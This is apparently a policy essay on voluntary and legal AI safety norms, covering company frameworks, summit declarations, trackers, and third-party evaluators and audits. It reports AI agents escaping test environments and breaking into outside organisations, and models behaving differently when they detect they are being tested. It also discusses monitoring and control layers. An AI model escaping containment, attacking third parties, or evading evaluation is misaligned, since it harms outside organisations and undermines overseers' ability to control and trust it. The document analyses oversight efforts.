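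The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the Code of Practice offers them one way to comply. Most leading Western developers signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and demonstrate its compliance in another way.

Anthropic and GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, say that company frameworks helped shape the European and American rules. The wording of SB 53 supports this claim. The passages quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) require developers to explain how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which is close to what METR proposed in 2023.

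### What the laws left out

American law has adopted the safety framework but not the commitment to pause. SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds and doesn't require it to stop when a model crosses one. The first version of the RAISE Act barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but that ban was dropped in negotiations with the governor. The European Code is stricter, because its signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and their risk levels must be measurable. However, the developer still makes the first judgement about what is acceptable.

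SB 53 addresses decoupling by making it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own framework. This could lead companies to promise less. For example, a lawyer reviewing a draft has grounds to suggest changing "we will pause" to "we will consider pausing". A company may also rewrite its existing framework, as long as it publishes the new version and gives its reasons.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

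On 24 February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its policy with one without the pledge to pause. The new version separates what Anthropic intends to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It sets public goals for safety work, on which Anthropic will grade itself, and requires a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Anthropic did not cite the Californian law as a reason, and the timing alone doesn't show that it was one.

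Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- Its tests had not given clear answers. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, whose results were ambiguous too, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.
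- The American government had come to care more about competitiveness and growth than about AI safety.
- No company could provide some of the strictest safeguards alone. A RAND report had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic also gave a statement to Business Insider that blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

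The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. He also asks why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep.

In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee responds that the policy had always allowed revision and included a specific warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee concedes that readers could easily have taken the policy as a binding promise.

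METR's proposal would also have let a developer continue if it thought reckless competitors' work was too dangerous to leave unanswered, but only after it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would also have had to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic instead changed the rule before its models reached the levels at which the rule would have been hardest to keep.

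The critics seem right that Anthropic damaged the norm by withdrawing its pledge to pause. Such a pledge is most valuable when pausing would hurt the company that made it, and other developers have now seen the company most associated with the pledge withdraw it. Anthropic may well have been right that it could not keep the pledge, and an honest statement of what a company will do is more useful to regulators than a promise it expects to break.

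Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. OpenAI's framework, for instance, allows it to relax requirements in response to what competitors do. Yet in December 2025, METR counted all three among the eight companies, out of twelve, whose frameworks contained conditions for halting development. A framework can contain such a condition and still let the company avoid it easily.

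Anthropic says the earlier policy changed its practices. To meet its standard for models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons, the company built classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers. It switched on this level of protection in May 2025, and it says some other companies have since built similar classifiers. These safeguards were affordable, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the episode doesn't show how a framework works when compliance is expensive.

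### Declarations from four summits

Governments meanwhile held a series of AI summits, each of which produced a declaration.

| Summit | What governments endorsed | Who held back | Traceable change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Cooperation to identify and manage risks from frontier AI | No one prominent. The 28 countries that signed included the United States and China | Governments founded safety institutes, and some developers later gave them early access to models |
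| Seoul, May 2024 | Cooperation on safe, innovative and inclusive AI | China did not sign the ministers' statement | Little from the declaration itself, but the companies' separate promise brought new frameworks |
| Paris, February 2025 | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI | The United States and Britain | None known on frontier safety |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Secure and trustworthy AI, and wider access to it | No leading AI power. The United States and China both signed | None known on frontier safety |

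The Bletchley Declaration called on frontier developers to be more open about risks and on governments to develop their own policies. Around the time of the summit, four major developers also agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a report that, nearly six months later, three of the four had yet to give Britain's safety institute the agreed access. Later in 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic let the British and American institutes test some models before release.

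The leaders' declaration in Seoul, published by the Australian government as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), lists only ten countries and the European Union. About 60 countries and organisations supported the Paris statement. Britain declined because it thought the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation at the Paris summit.

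In New Delhi, more than 80 countries endorsed a declaration based on voluntary cooperation, even though the American delegation rejected global governance of AI. The declaration had roughly three times as many signatories as the one at Bletchley, but frontier safety had gone from the main subject to one theme among many. A few days after the declaration, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

The companies' promise in Seoul had more effect than any of the declarations, probably because it was more specific. Each company had to publish a particular kind of document by a set date, so anyone could see which companies had failed. It is hard to say what would count as breaking a declaration in favour of inclusive AI. The content of the promise came from METR and the first developers, while the governments provided the occasion, set the deadline and made missing it somewhat embarrassing.

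### Did companies keep their promises?

In 2023, before any company had published a safety framework, the White House began collecting voluntary commitments from AI companies. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that eventually signed. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. A company got a point for each yes supported by documents it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 answers and agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

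The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, but it signed a year after the first companies. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure must be right, because no company got full marks on the three questions about weights. The five that scored above zero could therefore have earned at most two-thirds each, which limits the average to 20.8%.

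These scores measure what companies disclosed, which is not always what they did. A company may have excellent security and not disclose it, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. Scores can also be too high. Most companies got full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound, but half of the 16 didn't make models that produce them. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms makes some abuse harder to detect.

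The scores also cannot show what the White House commitments changed. A company that was already testing its models for dangers got the same point as one that started because of the commitments. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were closer to the commitments from the start.

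Trackers of the Seoul commitments disagree partly because they use different tests. METR counts published frameworks, while the Midas Project, an NGO that monitors AI companies, asked whether each company had met every part of its promise. Its February 2025 report found that most of the original signatories had not, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). According to a forum post written soon after the summit, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, people were paying almost no attention to what the existing frameworks said or whether companies followed them. That has become less true because of the trackers.

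The AI Safety Index covers more than companies' promises. For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute, an American NGO, gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators for nine companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

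| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade in winter 2025 | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | C− |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | D− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not graded | F |

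Four of the nine companies had no published framework. Two of those, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), had promised one in Seoul two years earlier. Z.ai still scored slightly above a fail, partly because reviewers gave it credit for its safety team. The published frameworks also had weaknesses. Thresholds were rarely numerical, OpenAI's leaders could overrule their own safety advisers, and xAI had not said who would decide what to do when a model crossed a threshold.

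The letter grades deserve some caution because the institute could not verify what companies said about themselves, and a different panel might have weighed the same evidence differently. The institute also campaigns on AI, and its indicators include whether a company answered its survey and whether the company endorsed a 2025 statement against building superintelligence that the institute organised. A company could reasonably reject that statement and still test its models carefully.

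There is also little sign that bad grades make companies improve. Among the eight companies graded in both editions, one grade rose, four fell and three stayed the same. The indicators and the panel changed slightly between editions, so small changes in grade mean little. But xAI, which had answered the survey in earlier years, didn't answer it this time, and its grade fell from D to F.

Other ratings show that early leaders can fall behind. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) ranks developers by how much they disclose about their models. Among the six companies it scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second place in 2023 to fifth and sixth in 2025, while AI21 and Anthropic rose from fourth and fifth to first and second.

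### What public letters changed

Public letters have been better at making a concern respectable than at getting companies to do what the signatories asked. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no leading developer stopped. Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Signing did not require them to do anything specific. Britain announced the Bletchley summit the following month, so the statement may have helped put the subject on governments' agendas, but ministers were already discussing AI after the success of ChatGPT.

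Employees may have more influence than outsiders because companies need them. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes an early 2026 letter in which nearly a thousand staff urged their companies to resist pressure from the American military to loosen limits on the use of AI. Anthropic had just lost favour with the Pentagon for refusing to allow mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI still signed an agreement with the Pentagon, though it said the terms kept similar limits. The letter may have made those limits more important to OpenAI, but Anthropic's public dispute with the Pentagon could also explain them.

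"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, had more support from management. Its signatories included senior executives, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the American government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026), but did not ask their employers to slow down.

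OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, it said the world might at some point need to pace AI progress and offered to help develop the tools. But the letter can't explain much of that position, because the AI Safety Index, published three weeks earlier, records that Anthropic and OpenAI had already endorsed the option of a slowdown. The Index cites Pachocki as a co-author of OpenAI's announcement.

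A security failure seems to have influenced OpenAI more than the letter did. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause training. The letter came out a week later, when many people in the industry already had a new reason to sign. The American and Chinese governments agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI, but there is no public evidence that the letter influenced them.

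The letter has so far brought public endorsement, but no formal adoption or clear change in behaviour. It could still matter later, because an executive who has signed a call for tools to slow AI development will find it harder to oppose a government that tries to build them.

### Why did the norm spread, and why did it weaken?

Persuasion and shared staff probably explain the first few frameworks, while promises to governments and the prospect of regulation better explain the later ones. Competition explains the retreat from these norms better than their spread.

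The early history involved a small circle of people. METR credited much of the content of its proposal to Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, where Anthropic's founders had also worked. He later joined the US government's AI safety institute. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR present the idea, later joined Anthropic. People who know and trust each other can agree on a policy quickly, which may be why the first three frameworks were so alike. But people move to organisations that already share their views, so the moves may be as much a result of the agreement as a cause. The moves explain little about why Naver in South Korea or G42 in the United Arab Emirates published a framework.

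Officials also heard the case for the norm early. When METR published its proposal in September 2023, it could already cite discussions of responsible scaling by a Californian state senator and Britain's technology secretary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then presented his company's policy at Bletchley. Governments heard about the norm from a company that had already adopted it, which made it look practical. They may also have liked that it did not require them to pass a law.

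The timing of the later frameworks is consistent with fear of regulation. Companies published them in clusters before the Paris deadline, and the Future of Life Institute reports that fuller versions appeared as European and American compliance dates approached. The White House commitments were explicitly meant to last until regulations covered the same issues, and a company that expects rules has good reason to start with ones it finds acceptable. But fear of regulation can't explain why METR and Anthropic moved first, since both wanted governments to act. That fear is also hard to distinguish from a wish to look responsible in front of ministers.

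Anthropic hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies would compete to have better safeguards. Its rivals copied its safety framework, but there is little sign that they did so to win customers. ISO 14001 spread because buyers demanded the certificate from their suppliers, but no comparable group of customers seems to have refused to buy an AI model because its developer lacked a safety framework. If large customers began to refuse, competition might start to support the norm.

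For now, competition mostly works against the spread of safety norms. A developer that pauses alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, and the world is hardly safer if those rivals carry on. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index complain that every developer can treat strict safeguards as optional when competitors do not apply them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes from the Index that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement.

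Anthropic and OpenAI say they would support a pause if other well-resourced developers, including Chinese ones, stopped on the same verifiable terms. This differs slightly from a prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios calls the companies' situation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would gain by continuing even if all the others stopped, so an agreement to pause would need penalties. If Anthropic and OpenAI mean what they say, their main problem is trust, and reliable inspection might be enough to solve it. But neither company has said what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide, so it is hard to tell a company that is waiting for the others from one that would never stop.

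## Can third-party evaluators hold AI developers to safety norms?

Outside evaluators can find and publish evidence that a developer's safety measures are failing, but in 2026 they could usually examine only what the developer let them see. OpenAI and Anthropic promised in September to bring evaluators inside their companies. OpenAI's first agreements, in November, gave evaluators much less access than its chief executive had promised. Illinois will require audits of the largest developers from 2028, but for now, if a developer refuses access, an American evaluator can do little except say so publicly.

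### Testing, auditing and investigating

Before OpenAI released its Astra model, the non-profit SecureBio tested the model's abilities in biology. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days, but SecureBio got four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio had to reduce the scope of its work, and it disclosed all this under the same standard.

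Auditors examine how a company works. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the non-profit Transluce describes a six-week review of the tests that OpenAI uses to check its models' alignment, meaning whether they do what their developers intend. Rather than testing whether a model deceives people, Transluce assesses whether OpenAI's own tests would catch the deception.

Investigating starts after something has gone wrong. One of the companies that OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026 was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, examine its internal records. These were the terms:

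- **Access:** the team had two days on site, then two more invitations, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).
- **Payment:** METR said it took none from OpenAI for the work, according to CNBC (2026).
- **Publication:** the team published its own report in August, including an account of the weaknesses in its methods.

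The three investigators had six days each on site, or at most 18 working days in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". The public still learned a good deal from the report about the scale of the attack. But OpenAI decided whether to invite the team back, and an investigator who can't count on a third visit has to choose carefully what to read during the first.

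### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

In 2020, a report published by OpenAI recommended a task force to study how to conduct and pay for third-party audits of AI developers. Miles Brundage, who later led policy research at OpenAI, now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. "Frontier AI Auditing", which he wrote with 47 others, is the most detailed plan for them so far.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check whether a company's claims are true and whether its practices meet its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Suppose a developer says its filters block 99% of requests for help with bioweapons. An auditor would check the figure by testing the filters with its own requests. It would also ask whether 99% is good enough under the company's safety framework, and who in the company can switch the filters off.

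The audits would cover the risks of deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. They would also cover models that only the company's staff can use. This matters because a model can cause damage before its release, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

The plan has four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much confidence they deserve. At level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge one system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. At level 2, which they think the leading developers should reach soon, auditors see more confidential information, take less on trust and examine the company as a whole. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

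Nobody can yet do an audit at level 3 or 4, so for the next few years even a good audit will not rule out that a determined company hid something. A scale that makes this clear is useful because a reader might otherwise take any favourable audit as proof of safety.

Depending on the level of the audit, auditors would need access to staff, the inner workings of models, training processes, and records of the company's decisions and use of computing power. To protect trade secrets, a few auditors might read the most sensitive documents on site under a confidentiality agreement. Conclusions would expire when the facts behind them changed. For example, a finding about a model's safeguards may be out of date within days if the company updates the model.

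To protect their independence, auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, use standard contract terms so that companies couldn't shop for a lenient auditor, and wait for a set period before moving between auditing and industry. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that Congress created after Enron's collapse, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

The plan is weakest on funding. Brundage and colleagues don't settle on an alternative to payment by the audited company, although audits in Gujarat became honest only after plants stopped choosing and paying their auditors. Some of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know better than most what evaluators currently aren't allowed to see, but they also have an interest in the plan, because their employers would probably get more work if companies adopted it.

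### The promises of September 2026

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly promised to do the same and to give the evaluators "employee-like access". Embedded evaluators work inside a company for weeks or months and can examine training and internal use as well as the finished model.

The best argument for embedding evaluators inside AI developers is that tests just before release come too late. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, warns that a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests. An outsider who first sees the model two weeks before its launch can't prevent that.

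Anthropic's first embedded evaluators come from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. NPR reports that they will have access similar to employees'. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though it says money for evaluation should eventually come from a common pool or from governments. Accenture also has a deal to promote Anthropic's AI to businesses, so an unwelcome finding could put that income at risk too. Neither company's press release mentioned this conflict of interest. Arthur Andersen faced a similar risk when it both audited Enron and sold it consulting services.

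On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary and has four layers of control, as the National Law Review sets out:

1. Controls inside the company monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
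3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the auditors' reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a company that ignores it faces no penalty. The signatories did not settle who counts as independent, what the auditor must test or what the board must do about a bad report. They also did not promise to publish the results, so outsiders may be unable to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. The promise to be audited will therefore be much harder to check than the promise made in Seoul to publish safety frameworks.

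### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. A spokesperson told CNBC that the three had broken company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Balesni and Korbak said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him for communicating with METR, but gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He suspected the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's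 commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked company secrets. He denies leaking any.

OpenAI rejects this account. Its research leaders said in a statement that an investigation had found a breach beyond what the three described in their public letter, that OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns, and that it was about to sign contracts with outside assessors (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the three had allegedly given confidential information to a safety organisation (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). Later reporting by the same newspaper suggests that the dismissals began with an investigation into leaks, according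 to Wiblin in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*.

OpenAI has not said publicly what the breach was, so outsiders can't judge who is right. Both sides could be partly right if the researchers broke a rule that OpenAI would have enforced less strictly against people who spoke to outsiders less often.

The dismissals could weaken evaluation, whatever the reason for them. An evaluator needs employees to explain which records matter and what the official documents leave out. Balesni wrote in a public post, reported by CNBC, that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outside groups. Employees who don't know why three colleagues were fired have good reason to tell an evaluator as little as possible.

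### OpenAI's first embedded assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and on the assessors' own announcements.

| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI chooses which employees it may talk to |
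| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success | It covers one training run, less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

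Apollo's team will have far more access than evaluators had before. Its six members will work inside OpenAI for four months, or roughly 500 working days in total if all six are full-time, compared with 18 for the Hugging Face team. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, they can study training data and code, read models' reasoning and the rewards they received, and question versions of a model saved partway through training.

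Evaluators still have less access than employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A worried employee therefore couldn't discuss a concern with the evaluators without OpenAI knowing.

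OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time, and that assessors may ask to talk to other employees. Some limits are reasonable, since a company's internal messages include personal matters and trade secrets unrelated to safety. But Altman must have known that when he promised employee-like access. Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

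The choice of the assessors' tasks may matter more than the Slack messages. As thezvi notes, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo and METR may discover that a model is dangerous, and Transluce may discover that OpenAI's tests are poor, but no assessor is responsible for finding out whether OpenAI skipped a test that its safety framework requires.

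### What the evaluators may publish

Apollo Research negotiated fairly strong publication rights with OpenAI and will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information from them, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding makes OpenAI look bad. OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons. Apollo may explain these limits publicly, a right its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency".

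Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week during training. Apollo can't publish this unless it confirms the claim from other evidence or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this weakens its conclusions, but readers may never learn what the engineer said.

This arrangement puts some pressure on OpenAI not to stay silent, because a report full of refusals would look bad. It works less well if every report contains a few refusals and readers get used to them. The evaluator also has to be willing to write something embarrassing about a company it hopes to work with again.

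### Money, staff and bargaining power

Money has become less scarce, at least for the best-known evaluator. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, CNBC reports, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. That is about ten times as much per month, although donors may pay out the commitments over several years. But METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, and its chief executive, Beth Barnes, says it is struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Many of the people who can do this work could presumably earn far more at the companies METR evaluates.

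METR refuses payment from AI companies and their employees, but it isn't fully independent of them. It has disclosed that working with unreleased models and using AI products without paying full price give it a reason to keep relations cordial. A company that dislikes one of METR's reports can stop inviting METR back.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power". Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI models can do, said evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. An evaluator can reject these terms, but the company may then find another evaluator that accepts them, or launch without one.

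Koivula and Tlaie proposed in 2025 that leading developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or $9.5 million to $50 million a year for spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. Two companies at the top of that range could pay for more evaluation than METR's recent commitments would cover. The fund would also rotate assessors who worked with a single company and give them a protected way to report interference.

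A fund like this would remove the evaluator's fear of losing a client. It would not guarantee access, since a company that joined voluntarily could still leave if the fund sent an evaluator it found too inquisitive. Koivula and Tlaie suggest sanctions for companies that retaliate, but it is hard to see who would impose them without a law.

### What can an evaluation show?

Even an evaluator with money and access can't prove that a model is safe. One reason is that rare failures are hard to find. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 tasks, and an evaluator tests it on 1,000. The chance of seeing the failure even once is:

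$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 9.5\%$$

An evaluator would need to run about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks. If customers then gave the model a million tasks, they could expect about 100 such failures. SecureBio's four days don't allow for much testing of this kind, though good evaluators improve their chances by looking for situations where failure is likely.

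The calculation also assumes the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use. Earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI found that models may behave differently when they detect a test. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that developers are "losing the ability to evaluate" models when the models believe no one is watching. If he is right, more hours of testing may not help much, and evaluators will need records of what models did during training and ordinary work, both of which Apollo's agreement with OpenAI covers.

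Evaluating several AI agents working together is even harder. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step from a model to a whole system to several agents adds new sources of variation. "It's a mess," she said. But results can be informative. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current AIs don't cheat on tasks to pursue a long-term goal of their own.

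Evaluators can also make dangerous mistakes. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI got onto the internet and compromised outside organisations during cybersecurity tests with Irregular, an evaluation company. The developers pointed to a "misconfiguration" involving Irregular. Irregular said the models had neither escaped a secure environment nor carried out a sophisticated attack. Whatever the exact fault, the case supports having someone check the evaluators too.

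### What the law requires

Illinois has gone further than any other American state in requiring independent audits of AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, the law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

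The law makes audits compulsory, but the developer will still hire its own auditor and so has an incentive to choose a lenient one. A compliance audit is also only as strict as the rules it checks. If a company's framework commits it only to "consider" a pause, an honest auditor will have to pass the company even if it considered one very briefly.

California has focused on the auditors. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. The original idea came from the non-profit Fathom, which proposed that a government license private groups to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on big developers for income could "start rubber-stamping stuff".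 Licensing can reduce that risk if the state is willing to withdraw licences.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI backed the Californian bills, although OpenAI did so only on the day Newsom signed them. OpenAI says it would prefer Congress to require assessments. In July, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that provides for independent verification organisations. OpenAI told one of the bill's sponsors that it supports that part.

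Another federal proposal could undo some of the state laws. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast about careers that address global problems, describes a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had circulated privately. It would have stopped states from requiring AI companies to get independent evaluations, publish safety plans or report incidents. After strong criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite that section, and it now seems willing to let states set standards for evaluators. Wiblin criticizes the bill and argues that Anthropic should go further. A single national rule could be better than fifty different ones, but only if Congress replaces the state audits with something at least as strict.

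Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry organisation that would test advanced models before deployment, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers. Unless Congress acts, the AI organisation would differ in an important way, because brokers are legally required to join their body and a government agency oversees it.

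The EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluators but does not require them, according to NPR. Companies that sign the Code of Practice accept a stronger duty to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. A European regulator could consider whether four days is adequate for a test that often needs 20.

### Private evaluators and government institutes

A government evaluator does not need a developer's money, but it can have the same trouble getting access to models. The UK AI Security Institute waited months for promised access after the Bletchley summit, and it tests some models before release because companies allow it to. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's protections against hacking, but the institute could not properly test the final safeguards before the launch.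 The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's word and on tests that OpenAI had arranged.

| | Private evaluators | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Access | By agreement, now including work inside OpenAI and Anthropic | By agreement, including tests before release |
| Money | Donors, investors or the developer | The British government |
| Pressure on independence | Fear of losing access, contracts or future jobs | Fear of losing access, and ministers' wish to attract AI companies |
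| Power to compel | None of their own | None of its own |

Government institutes can also use secret information about hackers and weapons, and ministers may listen to them more readily than to a non-profit. Private evaluators, however, can criticise governments as well as companies and work across borders without diplomatic difficulty. METR's 2026 study of the risks from AI agents, for example, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

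Neither kind of evaluator can force a developer to give it access, but other public authorities can. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model and fine a developer that refuses. American courts can order companies to hand over documents. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers may read the internal messages that OpenAI's embedded assessors cannot. But a lawsuit deals with past conduct and can take years, while an evaluator inside the company might notice the next problem before it causes harm.

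## Who should carry norms for frontier AI safety?

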